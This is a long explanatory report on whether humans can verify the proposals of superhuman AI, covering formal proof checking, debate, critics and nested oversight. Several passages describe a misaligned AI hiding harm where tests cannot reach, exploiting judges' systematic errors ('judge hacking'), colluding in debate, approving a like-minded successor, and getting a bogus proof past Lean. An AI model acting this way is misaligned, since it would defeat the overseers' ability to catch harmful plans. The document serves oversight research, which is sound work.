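Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it. MIRI had written a separate introduction to the case that year, *The Problem*, which warns that AI with the full range of human abilities now seems within reach.

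The book applies the argument about uncheckable plans to the hope that AI will solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI capable of solving it would have to be cleverer than humanity's geniuses, and that people could not trust such an AI until they had solved alignment. They say a human-level AI would be safer but would not find the answer. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that people's belief that they have solved alignment is not strong evidence that they have. In this report's terms, reviewers would approve bad alignment proposals almost as readily as good ones.

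Superalignment is the plan to use AI to align much stronger AI. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that AI is likely to speed up capability research before alignment research, because capability research appears easier to specify and verify. If so, reviewers will face more capable systems before they get much help in judging them.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, shares some of this worry. He thinks the whole effort could fail if people don't evaluate the work properly, especially research that nobody can test by experiment or check with formal methods. For some of that work, the available check is that "humans think about it", which he considers comparatively weak. But he also expects that AI could do much of the experimental research, including work that tests and improves ways of evaluating the rest. This suggests that the no-window view is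 more plausible for a new theory of alignment than for a claim that experiments can test.

Other critics dispute premise 4. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers tell AI agents to prevent an AI takeover and give them broad powers to do it, in the extreme case enough that the agents could take over themselves. Agents that learned to follow instructions when they had few powers would have to keep following them when they could do anything. According to the essay, it is at least plausible that today's ordinary training methods will achieve this. If they do, few of the agents' proposals will be harmful, and people may be safe without checking them. That would be a reason to trust the AI, but it would not make the veto more effective.

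A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Barrett and colleagues, who used the book's argument to test their method, found that the argument has to rely more on theory and indirect evidence than a safety case for a specific system does, and that parts of it have weaker justification. These criticisms are reasons to doubt that catastrophe is close to certain, but they don't show that people could spot a harmful plan from a superhuman AI, and the book's position is stronger on that narrower point.

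### A ban, and smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in the book's *Resources for Chapter 13* that the only real way forward is a long global ban on advanced AI development. This fits the simple model of a veto, in which a reviewer who can only guess should refuse everything from an AI that does more harm than good. A ban applies the refusal earlier, when people decide whether to build the system at all, and they can judge that without understanding any plan it might produce. Barrett and colleagues similarly observe that if people cannot understand highly advanced AI, knowing this may itself be useful.

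An effective ban on building superintelligence would also weaken premise 1. Nobody would need an AI capable of a pivotal act to stop others from building it, and the weaker systems whose proposals people can check would be useful enough. The window would be useful for as long as the ban lasted.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use that time to become more intelligent. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also from the book's supplement, presents this as one of the most hopeful strategies, though not an easy or guaranteed one. Even if the enhanced researchers failed to solve alignment, they might be better at designing treaties and institutions that reduce the danger. Yudkowsky wants them to be intelligent enough that they no longer expect things to work that sometimes don't, but he does not say how they would solve alignment.

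Beren (2025) objects in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* that highly enhanced humans would effectively be a successor species, and that aligning them may be harder than aligning AI. The usual proposal is to select embryos over several generations, potentially producing people with IQs in the 300s or higher. Everyone else would then have to decide whether to accept these people's solution to alignment, and would face a comprehension gap of their own. They might find it easier to trust other humans than an AI, but they would have to rely on that trust because they could not check the work.

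## The view that checking stays possible where making does not

People can often check work they could never have produced themselves. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made this point against Yudkowsky in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that verifying is much easier than generating in almost every field of research and development. He called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI's most important proposals probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and he said this one was not central to his hopes for alignment. He seems to have said little about it in public since, so his view may have changed.

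Christiano also expects AI to become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks systems that suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose fixes will arrive well before any that can double the pace of AI research. He expects that AI able to do that will greatly speed up alignment research too. He considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because many smaller contributions, such as a convincing demonstration of the danger, could each lower the risk. If he is right, people can get what they need from a long series of modest proposals, each of which they have some chance of checking. His forecast has partly come true, since by August 2026 AI agents were leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work and no catastrophe had followed. Nobody knows how much more help people will get before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

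He doesn't claim that people can check everything. A footnote to the post lists difficulties for alignment, including an AI that tampers with sensors by exploiting facts people have never come across. Reviewers might miss the tampering even after examining the proposed action for a very long time. He also mentions actions whose bad effects don't show for years.

### The argument from complexity theory

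Much of the intuition that checking is easier than making comes from computer science. Finding a factor of 8,633 between 2 and 90 may take dozens of trial divisions, but confirming that 89 is one takes a single division. The question of whether a number has a factor in a given range belongs to a class called NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer within such a limit without a certificate. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

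Wentworth pointed out the limit of this argument in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even a proof that P and NP differ would not show whether judging an AI's proposal is one of them.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts. As the newsletter Computer Things explains, this problem cannot be in NP, because a computer can solve any NP problem in exponential time, and no amount of time is enough to solve the halting problem.

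Readers replied that a reviewer doesn't have to rule on every program. If someone submits one whose halting depends on a deep question about arithmetic, she can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. She can also demand a proof along with the program, and reject any proof she can't follow. Similarly, many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. They accept a simpler format that leaves less room for harm.

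Sending back whatever is unclear leads to a high false-refusal rate. In the earlier worked example, 1% of proposals are harmful and a good one is worth 1. Suppose a strict reviewer refuses 99% of the harmful proposals but also 70% of the good ones, because she can't follow them. Her veto is worth having when the loss from a harmful proposal is between about 70 and 2,970, compared with about 6 to 470 for the careful reviewer. If the loss is 500, the average proposal is worth 0.25 with the strict reviewer and −0.06 with the careful one. Insisting on clarity can therefore keep a veto useful at higher stakes, but only if the AI can do the job in a way people can follow and harmful proposals rarely look clear and harmless.

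Wentworth doubts that harmful proposals will be so easy to screen out, because an adversary looks for cases that fool the reviewer. He argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He expects almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one error meant a death sentence. A commenter answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. That standard is reasonable when catching fraud leads to an investigation and missing it does limited damage, but not when a single miss does irreversible damage.

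The same commenter noted that security flaws can be extremely hard to find but are usually easy to confirm once pointed out. They had looked at entries to the underhanded C competition, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly with that help. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases where a flaw is hard to confirm, so it means little that they haven't seen any. In software, at least, someone who claims to have found a flaw can show that it is real by using it to attack the program.

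Another commenter compared the question of whether a plan is free of hidden harm to problems in the class co-NP, where every "no" has a short proof but a "yes" may have none. Anyone who finds the harm can point to it, but there may be no quick way to show that a plan contains none. It may be even harder to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world, because the answer depends on every possible reply to every possible move, as it does when working out who will win a board game. A person with a veto over a misaligned AI faces questions like these, which is one reason some researchers want a second AI to argue against the first. The second AI could point out a flaw that the reviewer would never have found but may be able to confirm.

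### The air conditioner dispute

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about how often people notice flaws in ordinary products. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Wentworth complained about the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, a one-hose portable model rated 4.7 stars. The machine draws in air from the room, cools part of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out the window. This slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so warm air leaks in from outdoors. A second hose, which Wentworth later priced at about $20, would let the machine use outdoor air to carry the heat away. He saw no customer review that mentioned the leak. He concluded that manufacturers don't fix problems that buyers don't notice, and that waiting longer doesn't make such problems obvious.

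Christiano replied that Wentworth was trusting a clever argument over a lot of people's reported experience. He estimated the share of the cooling that the leak undoes as

(*T*outdoor − *T*indoor) / (*T*exhaust − *T*indoor)

Each unit of air that leaves through the hose carries away heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures. The outdoor air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. At 32°C outdoors, 27°C indoors and 54°C in the exhaust, the loss is about a fifth of the heat removed. Christiano put the typical loss at 25–30%, citing official efficiency ratings and a product-review site's tests. Wentworth found problems with both. The reviewers had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official rating gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the outdoor air was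 just 1.6°C warmer than the room, so the incoming air hardly affected the result.

Wentworth decided to test his own single-hose machine with and without a second hose made of cardboard, and published the predictions beforehand in *Preregistration* (2022). He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least half, and his best guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%.

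Both were wrong. Wentworth reported two months later, in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), that the increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was 7.3°C cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, so much of the difference he had measured did not come from the machine. He therefore compared indoor temperatures with those from the machine-off test. On high fan, one hose had cooled the room by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C, which matched his original guess. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not registered it in advance. Subtracting 7.3°C from each of his original differences gives two hoses a smaller advantage, a factor of about 1.6 on high fan and 1.3 on low.

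One critic objected that the machine had made the room comfortable with a single hose, so its buyers may have got what they wanted. Wentworth kept his view but admitted some concern that he was avoiding evidence against it. He had also said beforehand that the example was cherry-picked, so even a clear result in his favor would have been weak evidence about how common unnoticed flaws are.

The test is better evidence about checking itself. Wentworth chose a measurement in advance and Christiano made a prediction about it, but the measurement turned out to reflect mostly something else. Wentworth discovered this only because he also ran a test with the machine off and understood what the result implied. Once he had pointed out the leak, nobody in the dispute had much trouble confirming that it existed, though they disagreed about how much it mattered.

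### Trust without understanding

The best evidence for Christiano's side comes from mathematics, where people now accept results without understanding why they are true.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points that are close enough together can land in the same place. The conjecture was that distant points can't either, and that another set of polynomial formulas will always undo the map. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

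(*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*)

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all land on (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can check the three points, and a mathematician can check the determinant with a brief calculation. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map, because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel and far fewer can be chosen freely. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz independently confirmed the result using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and extended it to every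 higher dimension.

The explanation came afterwards and is still incomplete. Tao explains that there are three points because a cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. He calls another step in the construction a miracle and has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for it. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, 2026) explains which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them. Mathematicians can be certain that the conjecture is false without any of these explanations.

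A counterexample is a short certificate. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases and have no certificate that simple, but a complete proof can serve as one if a machine checks every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about fifteen months to read it all. According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, the proof was also too large and interconnected for any single AI agent.

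Human experts check proofs slowly and miss errors. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and he took about a year to repair it. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is 10,000 to 15,000 pages long and has more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American (2015). Mathematicians announced it as complete in the early 1980s, but the part about quasithin groups had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

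Some mathematicians now rely on such checks before anyone has written a readable explanation. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow describes how Tristan Buckmaster announced three results about fluid equations that Lean had verified, but held back a fourth because its verification was unfinished. Anthropic doesn't think formal proof should replace explanations that people can understand, but says formal proof may be the only feasible way to keep up with what AI produces.

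### What a proof checker leaves to people

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms or earlier theorems. The kernel applies the same test to a proof by a misaligned AI as to one by a human mathematician. If the kernel works correctly, its acceptance guarantees that the theorem, as stated in the file, follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means.

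In a chat among Lean users, Loreaux jokingly posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that redefines powers so that any number raised to any power equals 1 (Loreaux and Ballard, 2023). The equation becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which no numbers can satisfy, so the theorem is trivially true. He imagined someone hiding the redefinition among 500 files of code. To guard against this kind of mistake, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

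People also have to check what a proof assumes. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. It exploits a function that extracts part of a text. In one unusual case, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, while the compiled program gives the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof used an option that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. A command that lists a theorem's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler, and the Lean team fixed the bug within five days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its own proof uses only the three standard axioms and leaves no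 steps unproved. A commenter on Fortnow's post thought that a wrongly written statement was a more likely problem than a bug. Another thought that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents could find and exploit a bug.

Some theorems are much harder to state correctly than others. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in a few lines of Lean, but those lines depend on definitions of 26 exceptional groups, among other things. An error in any of these definitions would change what the theorem means.

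The same difficulty arises outside mathematics. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that programmers have used tools like Lean to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Engineers could also write a formal statement that a switching plan keeps every line on a power grid within its limits, but nobody knows how to state formally that the plan does no serious harm. Before the Iberian blackout, the procedure that operators used to damp oscillations raised the voltage but kept it within the normal range. A correct proof that the procedure respected the voltage limits would have given no warning of the blackout.

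Even when a theorem is correct and states what people intended, they may need experts to tell them what to do about it. Suppose an AI produced a proof that a new attack works against some type of encryption. Lean could verify the proof, but only cryptographers who knew the systems in use could say whether the attack threatened any of them and whether organisations should switch to something else.

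### Which proposals people can check

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The tasks that are easiest to evaluate have a single number to improve, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, people can use experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof, but must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating such work. Experiments and formal methods help little with conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, and disagreements about it tend to persist. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, but treats work on overall strategies and safety cases as largely conceptual.

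He also warns that people's record of evaluating each other's research may be a poor guide to how well they will evaluate AI research. Researchers who judge a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, but they may find it harder to get such evidence about an AI.

Most of the individual proposals that people review today probably belong to the first two groups. A programmer can run tests on a code change, and a grid operator can simulate a switching plan. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so a code change can pass them all and still contain a back door.

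The highest-stakes proposals tend to be closer to conceptual research. A company deciding whether to release a new model, or a grid operator deciding whether to let AI agents act without approval, needs to know how the system will behave in untested conditions. The most informative experiment would be to go ahead, but then it would be too late to refuse. A limited trial can help if any harm would appear early and people could undo it. Without such a trial, reviewers must rely mainly on thinking and arguing, the method with the weakest record.

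A misaligned AI would still have a reason to put the harm wherever tests and proofs don't reach. But each property a reviewer can verify leaves the AI fewer places to hide harm and gives the reviewer more time to examine the rest.

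## The view that AI assistance can widen the window

Supporters of scalable oversight agree that an unaided reviewer will one day be unable to judge what an advanced AI proposes, but they think the comprehension gap that matters is the one that remains after she has had help. An operator could never retrace GridOptions' search through its switching plans, but she may not have to if a second AI shows her the one power line that a plan would overload. The helpers can also improve along with the AI under review, so the remaining gap could stay small while the unaided gap grows.

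Such help can make a large difference in the simple model of a veto. The struggling reviewer in the earlier example catches 30% of harmful proposals and refuses 25% of good ones. Suppose an AI critic reads every proposal first, and points out a real flaw in 80% of the harmful ones and an imaginary flaw in 20% of the good ones. The reviewer checks each alleged flaw and refuses a proposal only if she believes the flaw is real. She believes 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the imaginary ones, so she now catches 72% of harmful proposals and refuses 2% of good ones. Without the critic, her veto was worth having only if a harmful proposal did between about 83 and 106 times as much harm as a good one did good. With the critic, the range is about 3 to 350. The rates are invented, but they illustrate how a reviewer can become much more useful without learning anything new about power grids, because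 the questions she has to answer are easier.

### Critiques and smaller questions

A critic does the searching, so the reviewer only has to confirm what it found. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI models in both roles. Weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with or without a critic's comments. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

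The critic did not help in the other two pairings. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its criticism added little, and the judge checked the answers much less often when a critic was present. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake of trusting an objection without checking it. They also cite earlier findings that critics sometimes report problems that don't exist, and that larger models become better critics while their own work becomes harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether critics will keep up with the systems they criticise.

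Another way to help is to split a task into parts that a person can judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that people can each solve in a manageable time. An operator cannot judge a day-long plan for nine substations at a glance, but she can judge whether one line would stay within its limits at six o'clock if the neighbouring line failed. Iterated amplification automates the process. A person answers hard questions with the help of several AI assistants, developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the assistants for harder questions.

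Splitting a task has drawbacks. If a plan is safe only when 100 claims are all true, a reviewer who judges each with 99% accuracy has only a 37% chance of judging them all correctly. Harm can also come from how the parts fit together, as in the Iberian blackout. Whoever divides the task decides which questions people ask, so an AI in that role could leave out a crucial one.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method, called debate, in which a human judge has to check only the disputed part of an argument. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

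Their example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, an AI called Alice says there are 173 primes up to 1,024. There are 172, and a second AI, Bob, disputes her count. The judge doesn't want to test a thousand numbers, so she asks Alice how many primes lie in each half of the range. Alice says 97 in the lower half and 76 in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong too. Bob knows that the upper half contains 75, so he disputes that figure. Alice splits it into 38 and 38, and Bob disputes the second 38 because there are 37 primes from 769 to 1,024. After ten halvings they are arguing about a single number, 1,003, which Alice says is prime. The judge divides it by 17, gets 59, and rules for Bob. She has done ten additions and one division. For a range of about a trillion numbers, forty halvings would be enough.

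Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes P and NP to describe how far this can go. A judge who works alone can answer questions in P, and one who checks a certificate can settle questions in NP. In a debate, Alice's statement has to survive whatever Bob says next. If *H* is the judge's verdict on a question *q* after statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, Alice wins with best play on both sides when

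∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = yes

In words, she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge sides with her. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. They include who will win many board games. A novice can't tell whether a move in Go is good, but can watch two strong programs play the game out from there and count the score. Whether a series of actions is the start of a takeover is the same kind of question.

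The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge follows a fixed procedure, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and leave the question of how well debate works with people to experiments. In their own experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

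A debate about software could go the same way as the one about primes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI writing a large code change while another looks for faults. The critic says a certain function gives a wrong result. The coder traces through the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses an existing code library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can quickly look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

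### Flaws that nobody can locate

Bob could expose Alice's lie about the primes because he knew how many there were in each half of the range. But sometimes a debater can tell that an argument contains a mistake and has no practical way to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice says that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors without revealing them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob can't tell which without finding the factor, and RSA encryption is secure only because this is so difficult, so he has to guess. If Alice keeps splitting whichever range he picks into ten, he has a one in a million chance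 of still being in the right range after six rounds. The debate will almost certainly end with a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will rule for Alice.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning her more closely would not reveal it. A debater doesn't have to plan an argument like this, since such arguments arose on their own in earlier experiments. In a real dispute, both AIs might have good evidence that a grid plan was dangerous but be unable to name the dangerous step.

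One way round the problem is to make Alice write everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates that an honest AI can win with a realistic amount of computing. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form a human could judge. A coding AI, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

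Their newer proposal, prover-estimator debate, still narrows the dispute but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims as before. Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each one is to be true instead of picking one to attack. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human settles the last one. Alice's reward grows with the size of the error she exposes.

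Bob can be sure that the number has a factor in one of the ten ranges and still give each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice cannot find the factor, so she will probably choose a range without one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that range into ten as well, his estimate will be off by 0.01. She earns almost no reward from these rounds, and Bob does not have to find the flaw.

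The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim that might come up, and that her argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on any of its parts. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, when each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 10.

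A lower *ρ* makes a considerable difference because the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. For an argument with three levels, that is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 when it is 10, which would be a faint signal to train an AI on. The computation Bob needs also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each step. It includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to split each claim into only a few parts.

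If stability fails, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol errs on the side of safety. A reviewer with a veto would therefore refuse more good proposals but still catch the bad ones. Three of the current co-authors found a mistake in the original proof's definition of stability and corrected it in a revision dated July 2026.

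### Few judgements, but decisive ones

When debate works, it takes very little of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. They use cross-examination, an idea from 2019 OpenAI research that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, then that step's result and the two inputs it came from.

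For a computation with *s* steps, she needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. She can't read many fewer, because if the answer depends on *n* separate bits of input, she has to read at least log₂(*n*) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for every question that debate can settle efficiently. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step, and that the judge always checks that step correctly.

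With so few judgements, a single mistake by the judge can let the wrong side win. Random mistakes do limited damage, because several people can check the same step. Mistakes that people make reliably are more dangerous, because a debater can learn to steer towards them. Suppose a judge gets one question in 1,000 wrong. If the debate ended on a random question, she would almost always be right. But if a dishonest debater could choose from 1,000 possible endings, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was a question she gets wrong. With 5,000 endings, the chance would be over 99%.

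Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this "judge hacking" in their 2026 paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. The paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of such errors.

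Voudouris and co-authors suggest juries as a defence, provided the members differ enough not to share the same errors. Carro and colleagues tried this with AI judges. When seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. It did not rise when all seven were copies of one model. The varied panels also had different personas, so either kind of variety might explain the improvement. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers another defence, which assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions but that nobody knows which. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, can change some of the judge's answers. If Alice still wins, her case didn't depend on the answers he changed.

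### Helping two AIs to agree

Debate relies most on the judge when the arguments are hardest for her to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the AIs first try to settle their disagreement themselves. In their method, Disagreement Resolution, two AI models that have given different answers read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

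The test of Disagreement Resolution used 620 expert-level questions, mostly scientific, on which one of the two models was right and the other wrong. The judge was right 62.1% of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with ordinary debate, in which each model had to keep defending its first answer. The judge was right 57.0% of the time after reading the two models' separate explanations, and 19.6% with no help.

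A coin toss between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, so these judges did about as well with debate as they would have by guessing. Disagreement Resolution did better, but always choosing the better model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The benefit also varied. With one pair of models, the judge did slightly better with separate explanations (59.3%) than with Disagreement Resolution (56.5%). In further tests with that pair, the weakest judges gained from Disagreement Resolution, while stronger ones did a little better with debate.

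When the two models agreed, the judge adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. That is reasonable if the models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume, but it leaves the judge little say in the decision. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree on a wrong answer, and that a dishonest model would be as much of a problem here as in debate. A person in the judge's place would have a veto but almost never use it, much like Aghion and Tirole's boss when only her subordinate is informed.

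Jiang and colleagues also criticise how researchers have tested debate. Many experiments create a gap by hiding a text from the judge while letting the debaters quote it. The judge lacks facts but can reason as well as anyone, and a debater can close the gap with a good quotation. Someone overseeing a more capable AI might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Hiding a text imitates only one of the five sources of the comprehension gap, a lack of knowledge.

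### Chains of overseers and new concepts

Nested oversight divides the gap between a person and a very capable AI into smaller steps. A person checks an AI only slightly more capable than she is. Once she trusts it, it checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a direct check of the strongest system would succeed half the time, but four smaller steps would each succeed 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chain succeeds 66% of the time. Researchers would have to measure whether smaller steps are that much more reliable.

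The checks may not be independent. If a misaligned system passes the first check, it could approve a successor that shares its aims, and the person would have no direct way to notice. Engels and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in debate, where two advanced AIs might work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. In both cases, the person depends on at least one capable AI to tell her when something is wrong.

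The methods so far work around the limits of what people understand. Teaching is meant to extend those limits, and it is the natural response when people lack a concept that an AI relies on. Schut and co-authors tried it with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated lines of play it preferred from lines it rejected. They kept only the patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of the program and that human games did not already express well.

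Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices, all four did better on a new set of positions. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and four players is a very small sample, but the result suggests that experts can learn at least some of the concepts a superhuman system uses. Chess is a favourable case, because the players already knew the game very well and anyone can test an idea by playing it out. A grid operator might need months to learn a new concept that an AI uses, and for some concepts there may be no safe way to test whether the AI is right.

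### What remains for the person

All of these methods leave somebody with a question she must be able to answer, and pointing out a flaw doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems in which an AI judge picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the cause was the judge's own faulty logic, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Human judges can be misled too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that when they gave one side rhetorical tricks, human verdicts shifted 8.6 points towards it.

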